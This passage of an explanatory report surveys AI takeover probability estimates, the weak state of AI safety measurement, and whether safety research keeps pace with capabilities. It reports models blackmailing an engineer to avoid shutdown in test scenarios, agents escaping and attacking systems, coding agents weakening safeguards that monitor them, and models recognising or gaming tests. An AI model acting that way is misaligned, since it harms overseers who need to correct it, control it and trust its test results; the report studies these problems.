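Christiano's figures imply that the danger will grow. A steady 10% a year adds up to 27% over three years, so reaching 50% requires a risk averaging about 25% a year in the second and third years. If a takeover within a year would require the AI in the last row, his figures also imply roughly a 30% chance that such an AI, once it existed, would take over by the end of that year. This is only a rough inference, because he may not have assumed the same conditions for every figure.

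None of these estimates gives the chance that AI seizes a single grid or army. A takeover as Christiano defines it would include lasting control of many physical systems, so anyone who accepts his 10% should put the chance of at least one seizure at 10% or higher. Estimates of extinction are less useful here, since an AI could cause extinction without seizing any infrastructure or military system.

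Many well-known estimates are vaguer still. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "doom" can include people using AI to make weapons as well as AI escaping control. In a talk on why experts disagree, the physicist Nielsen (2025) puts more weight on dangerous technologies that AI would make easier to create. Someone could therefore think a seizure very unlikely and still give a high probability of doom.

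At the high end, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. The institute expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. This forecast doesn't include the probability that someone will build it. The paper also quotes Hinton, who once gave a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and another time put existential risk above 50%, with no date.

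### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, expect the technology to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, without needing drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

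Much of their case depends on how slowly institutions adopt AI where mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors who already suspected the illness. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly, and regulators often require them to.

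Narayanan and Kapoor did not put probabilities on their own predictions. In a separate 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster of AI takeover has neither past cases, like the millions of car crashes an insurer can draw on, nor a well-tested theory, like the physics an astronomer uses to calculate an asteroid's path, so any probability is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that forecasters choose questions that are easy to score. One forecasting site gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but it defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

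This is a fair criticism of every figure in the table above, as the gap between 0.24% and 12% illustrates. But it applies equally to a confident estimate of 0.1%. Irving would accept much of it, since he disclaims precision too. He concludes that people should stop and find out more, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures taken in expectation of superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

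Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI soon leaps far beyond people, though they accept that AI methods have advanced rapidly and could improve suddenly. They expect even a sudden advance to affect the economy gradually, because companies must first turn it into products and institutions must learn to use them. They also distrust benchmarks as a guide to practical ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but they argue that this reveals very little about its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge over skills that are harder to measure. The ability to hold a power grid against its engineers would be even harder to test, so by the same reasoning, impressive results in mathematics or hacking tests may reveal little about whether an AI could do it.

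The July attack exposed a weakness in the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of technical progress matters less. But most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model, so no customer had to adopt anything. Slow adoption protects utilities and armies from handing over control too soon, but it does much less to stop a break-in.

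### Would people hand control to unreliable agents?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what AI can do at its best and what it does every time. They note that self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because developers could not safely let cars learn from crashes. The same gap could keep agents out of control rooms. If the hypothetical grid scheduler made a decision every five minutes and got 99% of them right, it would make about three mistakes a day, and a utility would soon stop using it. At 99.99%, it would make one mistake about every five weeks, and managers might come to trust it.

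Reliability makes people more willing to delegate work to AI, but it also makes a later seizure easier, because people relax and stop practising the work themselves. Unreliability offers protection only while it is bad enough for people to notice. The protection also depends on buyers waiting for reliable systems, which the American military and infrastructure organisations have not always done. It is therefore stronger for jobs where failures are frequent and obvious than for advice that nobody can easily check.

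An unreliable hacking agent can fail nine times and still break in on the tenth, provided nobody has caught it. But after it gains control, one bad command could damage the equipment or alert the staff. Of the steps in a seizure, keeping control is therefore probably the one that unreliability hinders most.

The shared-cause calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Most of its 12% comes from assuming that a very capable AI would have a 90% chance of success at each step. Someone who puts the chance of such an AI at 50%, rather than 20%, would get about 30%. If the chance stays at 20% but cautious institutions, manual controls and the AI's own mistakes would limit it to a 50% chance of success at each step, the result is 0.6%.

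## Does safety research lack basic scientific tools?

Safety researchers can measure an AI system's abilities fairly well, but they are much worse at measuring how it will behave when nobody is testing it. They also have no accepted way to show that a dangerous failure is rare enough to tolerate. AI safety therefore has some science, but it lacks the evidence a utility or an army would need before giving an AI control of anything important.

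### The claim

Maike Osborne, a machine learning researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks people's ability to build AI systems is outpacing their ability to measure them. In *Maike Osborne*, a Future of Life Institute profile, Osborne says decision-makers rely on single scores from fixed benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) without knowing how uncertain those scores are or when they stop being valid. Osborne and an Oxford colleague, Fazl Barez, call the need for better tools urgent in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026).

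Janků, Reddel and colleagues wrote *We have no science of safe AI* for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, when GPT-4 was still a leading model. They tried to assess advanced AI with three questions adapted from safety standards for car electronics: how bad a failure could be, how likely it is, and how much control people would have over it. They concluded that failures might be extremely bad, but found no sound way to estimate likelihood or control.

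Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the field has not worked out what its numbers mean. A model that scores 80 on a safety test is not necessarily twice as safe as one that scores 40, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The scores may not even put models in order. If model A is more honest than B in one setting, B more than C in another, and C more than A in a third, no single number can rank them. This matters because engineers calculate risk by multiplying probabilities by harms, which requires numbers that behave like real quantities. Perrier's proposed remedy, still only an outline, would combine the mathematics of measurement, the standard units of physical science, and the methods psychologists use for traits they can't observe directly.

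A 2023 UK government paper noted that there were no universally agreed measures of an AI's most dangerous characteristics. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) still finds no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

### What aviation and nuclear engineers can measure

Older industries have explicit safety targets. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators set response times for reactor computers and model thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

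To check that a new aircraft meets the target without flying it for a billion hours, engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate how often a dangerous combination would occur. If two unrelated parts each fail once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. The calculation works because engineers understand the parts well enough to make sure they fail for different reasons. A second copy of an AI model is a poor backup because it will often make the same mistake as the first.

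Software is a problem for aviation too. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a low failure rate for software. Aircraft makers therefore rely on strict development rules as well, and on code that engineers can read and trace back to a requirement. Engineers can't do the same with an AI model, because nobody wrote its numbers by hand. The comparison with aviation is a little unfair to AI testers, because aviation's tests are sufficient thanks to a good understanding of how the machine works, which AI testers lack.

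### Do the tests measure the right thing?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is the largest review of construct validity in AI. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts divided up the papers and answered 21 questions about each.

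Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so roughly 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and just over half offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

The benchmarks can still be useful despite these results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a difference between two models can be real even if nobody calculated its uncertainty. The review is somewhat imprecise, since two experts who read the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the findings are mostly about other kinds of test.

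A poor test can make a model look less able or more able than it is. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a model that solves a logic puzzle but loses marks for formatting the answer wrongly. A model that passes a multiple-choice medical exam may look more like a doctor than it is.

Some safety tests also mostly measure general ability. Janků and colleagues cite research which found that around half of the usual safety benchmarks were highly correlated with it. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, had an 81% correlation with general ability, probably because more capable models know more facts. A developer could therefore report better safety scores every year without doing any safety work. The correlation was about −50% for MACHIAVELLI, which measures manipulative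 and harmful behaviour in interactive stories, so more capable models tended to do worse on it.

The British Cooling Tower range seems to be a valid test of whether a model can reach undefended industrial controls, but it would be a poor test of whether an AI could seize a power grid.

### Tests that a model can recognise or learn to pass

Even a valid test can stop working once people start rewarding good scores. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy in 1975. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an August 2026 essay by Gasser and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI makes the problem worse because test results can feed directly into a model's training. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it, but an AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending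 it.

Sometimes a model's training data includes the tests used to evaluate it. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data. It is harder to tell whether a model has learned to behave well in general or only in tests. AI companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

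Models can also notice that they are in a test, and the newsletter Against Moloch's *AI Radar #28* calls them "alarmingly good" at it. People usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in real use, which might hide the danger. But a model can also behave worse when it thinks it is in a test, so the results might exaggerate the danger. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked real computers while believing they were simulated.

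Gasser and colleagues recommend that benchmarks expire unless someone confirms that they still work, and that regulators regularly check whether scores match what happens in real use. That would require good records of how AI behaves after release, but a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that monitoring of released systems was much less developed than testing before release. Major AI companies have promised outside evaluators more access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that evaluators still need methods to turn this access into useful results.

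### Why rare failures are so hard to rule out

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical charity testing an AI agent that handles donors' records. The agent leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agent can't leak a record, or even that it won't.

A short calculation shows how much the charity has learned. If each test independently has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

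(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

The table applies the rule to the hypothetical grid scheduler, assuming that it makes a decision every five minutes.

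| Trials without a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Time the scheduler needs to make that many decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 5 weeks |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 29 years |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 285 years |

To show that failures happen less than once in ten million trials, testers need 3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the total to about 47 million. Simulations could test short, simple decisions quickly enough to make this possible, but it is close to hopeless for agents that work for hours. If each trial took as much time and money as the fastest successful run on Britain's Zero Energy test range, 30 million trials would cost $1.5 billion and take 10,000 agents working in parallel almost two years.

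Smaller tests can easily miss failures that matter. Anthropic found six break-ins in its own records of 141,006 runs. At that rate, a developer who ran 10,000 tests would have about a 65% chance of seeing none.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. The July attack on Hugging Face violated the independence assumption because agents drew one another into it.

A system that acts differently under test breaks the second assumption and makes the bound meaningless. Suppose a model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. It would pass all 30 million trials whether its failure rate in real use was one in ten million or one in two. If the model did not recognise 1% of the tests, and those tests were otherwise typical, only 300,000 trials would count. The bound would then be one in 100,000, 100 times weaker. But testers would not know how many tests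 the model had recognised, so they could not rely on that figure either.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does. If they could reliably read a model's intentions, it would matter much less whether the model recognised a test.

Researchers are not close to explaining neural networks completely. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was shifting away from this goal, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

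Some older objections to interpretability now look weaker. Janků and colleagues thought it would be hard to trace a decision to particular neurons, the small units that make up a network, because one neuron might respond to both cats and cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model each have one main job. That should make models easier to study, but knowing what each neuron does is still far from enough to predict what billions of calculations will produce together.

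For now, interpretability is better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a monitor shows that a model is planning to hide its work from staff, staff have a good reason to stop the model. If the monitor shows nothing, it may have missed such a plan. Researchers can estimate how often a monitor misses these plans by deliberately building models that have them, but a model that developed a plan by itself might represent it differently.

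Interpretability could also make ordinary tests more informative. Against Moloch reports that Apollo Research and another group, AVERI, want evaluators to have access to models whose awareness of being tested can be turned up or down. If a model behaved equally well at both settings, its good test results would be much stronger evidence of safety.

### What formal proof can cover

A mathematical proof would be stronger than any test, because it covers every situation within its assumptions. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that small neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions would never give certain kinds of advice in specified situations. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has about 30 million times as many adjustable numbers. The work needed for a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

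Proving that an AI won't try to gain control of a power grid requires a mathematical definition of trying to do so, and nobody has one. This may be a worse problem than size. By contrast, engineers can define in numbers what it means for two aircraft to be too close.

Proof is more useful for the simpler software around a model. A utility could put a small program between its scheduler and the power stations to reject any plan that left too little spare capacity. Engineers could then prove that no such plan would get through. AI systems can now write proofs millions of lines long, and because a separate program checks every step, the engineers would not have to trust the AI. But the guarantee would fail if the readings from the grid were false or the scheduler found another route to the equipment.

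### Tools that already work

AI safety researchers already use some of the scientific tools their field is said to lack. Capability tests are the most established, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of them. If a model breaks into a test network, researchers know it can do so under those conditions. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have held back, or might have succeeded with better instructions or software.

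Statistical methods are improving as well. The AI Security Institute has developed a way to analyse small sets of related results, and a tool that keeps running a test only while its results remain uncertain. Both address the weakness that Bean and colleagues found in 84% of benchmark papers.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrowed a method from psychology to analyse eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. In its usual form, the method estimates the chance that a model gives the safe answer to a question as

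1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's level of the trait, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1.5, a model one unit above the question's difficulty gives the safe answer 82% of the time, and a model one unit below does so 18% of the time.

They found that three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score. The method could also detect simple attempts by a model to score badly on purpose. This is progress towards what Perrier wants, and it uses tools that have existed for decades. But none of the three traits is a tendency to seek control, the trait that matters most for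 whether an AI would seize infrastructure or military systems.

Rabanser and colleagues have also made reliability measurable. Their 12 measures cover whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with changed conditions, predicts when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm when it fails. To measure consistency, they run each task five times and calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its results are consistent, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

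A study of 15 models found that two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed before, and rewording an instruction could change the result. The models had become better at judging how confident to be. The evidence is fairly narrow because it comes from 165 general tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Newer models have since overtaken the best ones in the study.

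These measures would help a utility decide whether a scheduler was dependable enough to use, but they would not reveal whether it was misaligned. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share. A scheduler that behaved perfectly until it had gained its managers' trust would get excellent scores.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

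Aerospace and other high-risk industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Janků and colleagues describe four arguments that an AI developer could make, each of which becomes necessary when the one before it no longer holds. For the grid scheduler, they might look like this:

1. **Inability.** The scheduler couldn't cause a disaster if it tried. Capability tests would support this, along with proof that it can't reach the switches.
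2. **Control.** It might be capable of causing a disaster, but the safeguards would stop it. The utility could show this by attacking its own safeguards and practising running the grid by hand.
3. **Trustworthiness.** It could get past the safeguards but wouldn't. This depends on tests of behaviour and on interpretability.
4. **Deference.** People can no longer judge the scheduler themselves, but other AI systems that they have reason to trust say that it is safe.

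Existing tools are much better at supporting arguments about inability and control than arguments about trust. As models become more capable, developers will therefore have to rely more on arguments about trust, for which they have the least evidence. A utility can delay this by limiting what its scheduler can reach, which keeps the argument from inability valid for longer.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and missed the dangers they were supposed to find. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake.

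### Is the scientific standard too slow?

Better tools will not help if they arrive too late. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true. This caution makes scientific findings trustworthy but slow to arrive. Svante Arrhenius first estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide emitted by human activity, about 80 years before scientists reached a consensus.

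AI changes so quickly that by the time researchers have carefully measured one generation, people are already using the next. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they submitted rather than risk having to work without AI.

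Cotra still doesn't want governments to abandon scientific standards. She expects looser standards would lead to vaccine bans and other bad policies more often than to sensible rules for AI. She hopes scientists can agree soon enough to justify serious technical standards, because AI agents now misbehave in public and give researchers plenty to study. Irving is less hopeful that they will agree in time.

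Cotra's hope seems reasonable for questions about today's systems, such as how often agents break out of tests. It is less convincing for systems that can outwit their testers, because researchers can't experiment on those until someone has built them. For such questions, Cotra suggests watching whose predictions come true. Her own forecast about rogue deployments can be checked around the end of February 2027, although it may be hard to score unless an agent attempts one.

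## Is safety research keeping pace with AI capabilities?

Safety research has made real progress, but AI capabilities are advancing faster. The number of safety researchers has grown more slowly than the computing power used for AI, and companies have often tightened their safeguards only after something went wrong. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how it uses AI in its own research, that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

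Keeping pace could mean that safety effort grows as fast as the rest of AI, that safeguards are ready before each dangerous new ability, or that the number of unsolved problems falls. The field could meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, it could double its staff every year and still finish each safeguard six months after the ability it was designed for appears.

### How fast capabilities are growing

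The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year.

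Epoch's newsletter reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would have brought the top score to about 167. By this rough estimate, the best models are half a year ahead of the trend.

A high score on the index doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office, and that none met its standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores.

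OpenAI's figures relate more directly to the work of improving AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so greater ability may not explain the whole increase.

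METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find fast progress in public models too, and warn that this progress is getting harder to measure. However, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, finds that agents still struggle with open-ended research, though it describes this result as tentative and in need of a larger sample.

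### Researchers, papers and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* adds up estimates of full-time staff at organisations that work on AI safety, and gets totals of about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in non-technical work, such as policy. In 2022, the same author estimated 300 and 100. Part of the growth may reflect better counting, because the later list covers more organisations. The 2025 total may also be too high, because it includes 25 people at one university centre where a staff member guessed that only about a quarter of the work was relevant.

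More people are training for AI safety research. By one estimate, research fellowships in the field will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked in it a year earlier. Many of these graduates may not find jobs in the field.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used software to classify AI papers by title and abstract. It found that safety papers increased by 315% between 2017 and 2022 but made up only about 2% of AI research. The count ends in the year ChatGPT appeared, so it covers little of the boom that followed.

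Spending is the hardest measure to estimate because AI companies do not publish comparable safety budgets. If each of the 1,100 safety workers in the 2025 count costs $300,000 a year, the total is $330 million. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, notes that AI investment this year is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, which means more than $400 billion. Safety staff would cost less than 0.1% of that investment.

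This comparison leaves out the computing power that safety teams use, which could be worth more than their salaries. But safety teams don't always get the computing power that companies promise them. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported the next year, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received it.

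EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's contributions to safety and alignment, counted in weeks of work, rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracks. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety, and the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face. It describes the count as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort.

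For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

| Measure | Period | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | Doubles every nine months | 2.5-fold |
| Technical safety researchers | 2022–2025 | 300 to 600 | 26% |
| All safety staff | 2022–2025 | 400 to 1,100 | 40% |
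| Safety papers | 2017–2022 | Up 315% | 33% |
| Safety and alignment work at OpenAI | January–September 2026 | Up 77% | 2.4-fold, if it continued |

Only OpenAI's recent growth comes close to that of the chips, and that figure covers one company in the months after a serious failure. Safety research might not need to grow as fast as the chips, since one good idea can be worth more than a hundred extra researchers. But even matching their growth might not be enough, because a field that starts far too small will stay too small if everything grows at the same rate.

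### Are safeguards ready in time?

How long defenders have to prepare a safeguard depends partly on how soon a dangerous ability reaches open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can remove these models' protections, and no company can withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability. Once a closed model can break into a type of industrial network, utilities may have about half a year to strengthen theirs before an open-weight model can do the same.

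Companies have not always been ready to control AI agents even on their own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training again. Pausing is a sensible safeguard, but OpenAI did it after a failure both times.

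Progress on chatbot safety is more encouraging. The evaluation lab Transluce simulated 690,853 users in distress and compared how several generations of models responded. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explicitly endorsed suicide in 2% to 3% of cases, while the current ones never did. OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of conversations, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5, a current competitor, still did so in 36%.

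Platformer links this improvement to public concern and a series of lawsuits, so the safeguards came after people had been hurt. Companies can learn from failures that are small enough to survive and common enough to study, but they might not get that chance if an AI gained lasting control of a power grid.

### Alignment training that carries over to new situations

Anthropic found that, in invented scenarios, some of its Claude models would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one of the clearest advances of 2026, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated what kind of training would stop this, and whether better behaviour would carry over to situations unlike those in the training.

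Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different sets of extra training examples, then tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Without extra training, it did so 22% of the time on average. The training set sizes below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Extra training | Size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
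| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because they look least like the test. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, whereas in the test the AI has to act. These examples also worked despite containing one twenty-eighth as much material as the largest set. Answer quality mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate rose to 19%.

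The model trained on advice also did best on a broader, automated check for misaligned behaviour. Training on close copies of the test is riskier, because a model can learn to pass the test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic had used such copies to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such copies.

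In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit survived later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) similarly found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

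These advances are real but limited. The tests cover a small number of scenarios, mostly on small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the methods work. They also don't claim that the methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, which is one suspected cause of the July attacks. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, yet one of those models, Opus 4.7, kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. In December, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

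### What remains undone

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 that brought together AI companies, universities and government institutes from 13 countries. The research its contributors still want includes:

- tests that work even when a model knows it is in a test;
- clear limits on abilities and tendencies that could undermine human control;
- ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems;
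- ways to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable;
- safeguards for open-weight models that users cannot easily remove;
- monitoring that can detect groups of agents working together.

Several of these problems are also the main obstacles to detecting a seizure. An AI that behaved well only in tests, hid its reasoning and had a compromised supervisor could be well into a seizure before anyone noticed.

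The 2025 edition covered three areas of research: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them in use. The new edition adds a fourth, preparing society for failures, because efforts to prevent harm have proved insufficient. An old problem has also got worse, because the contributors say that AI behaviour that undermines control has become a major difficulty for safety testing in practice. The addition of a research area can still be a sign of progress, since researchers must find a problem before they can solve it.

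Some of the delay comes from companies failing to use what researchers already know. The contributors think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they consider the science fairly mature for some harms, such as AI-generated images of child abuse.

### Could AI do the safety research?

Many people at AI companies hope AI will speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and argues this system could also work on safety. Thousands of copies could run experiments day and night, which might matter more than the slow growth in human staff.

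Early versions of automated safety research exist. Anthropic had Claude, working on its own, train other models to reduce common failures such as deception and flattery, and measured the results on public benchmarks. In an earlier experiment, Claude looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. People will face the same problem if AI becomes more capable than they are.

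The weak point is checking the results. An automated researcher trying to improve a safety score could, without any bad intent, do what Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5 and fix the behaviour in the test but not elsewhere. A misaligned one could do this deliberately, or leave a flaw in the next model's training that people would be unlikely to find.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap because agents leave detailed records, people can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept, and AI can help with reviewing. But agents also produce more work to review, their mistakes may be harder to spot, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Chan and colleagues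 think safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its success is harder to measure.

By mid-August, according to OpenAI, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every human workday. Suppose a person needs a quarter of a day to check one agent-workday properly. Checking everything would already take more than three-quarters of the researchers' time, and at four agent-workdays it would take all of it. To avoid this, they would have to either check only a sample, which might miss a rare and deliberate flaw, or let AI do the checking.

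Investigators already use AI tools to check other AI systems, but the tools are not very good. Alan Chan told reporters that those used on the Hugging Face agents' records were "super, super unreliable", Gioino reports. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI, including their own.

Automated research is most trustworthy when a separate program can check the answer, as with proofs about a utility's software, and much less trustworthy for judging whether a model would try to keep control of the utility.

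Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen measurements for tracking whether oversight is keeping up. These include how researchers divide their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, what permissions agents have, and how often agents subvert controls. Companies could also compare how much AI speeds up their safety teams and their other teams. If the other teams gained much more, automation would be making it harder for oversight to keep up.

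### Proposals to slow AI down

Pacing means slowing the development of more capable AI so that safeguards can catch up. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the US government, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. They warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". According to Platformer, the signatories included Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Google DeepMind and Meta.

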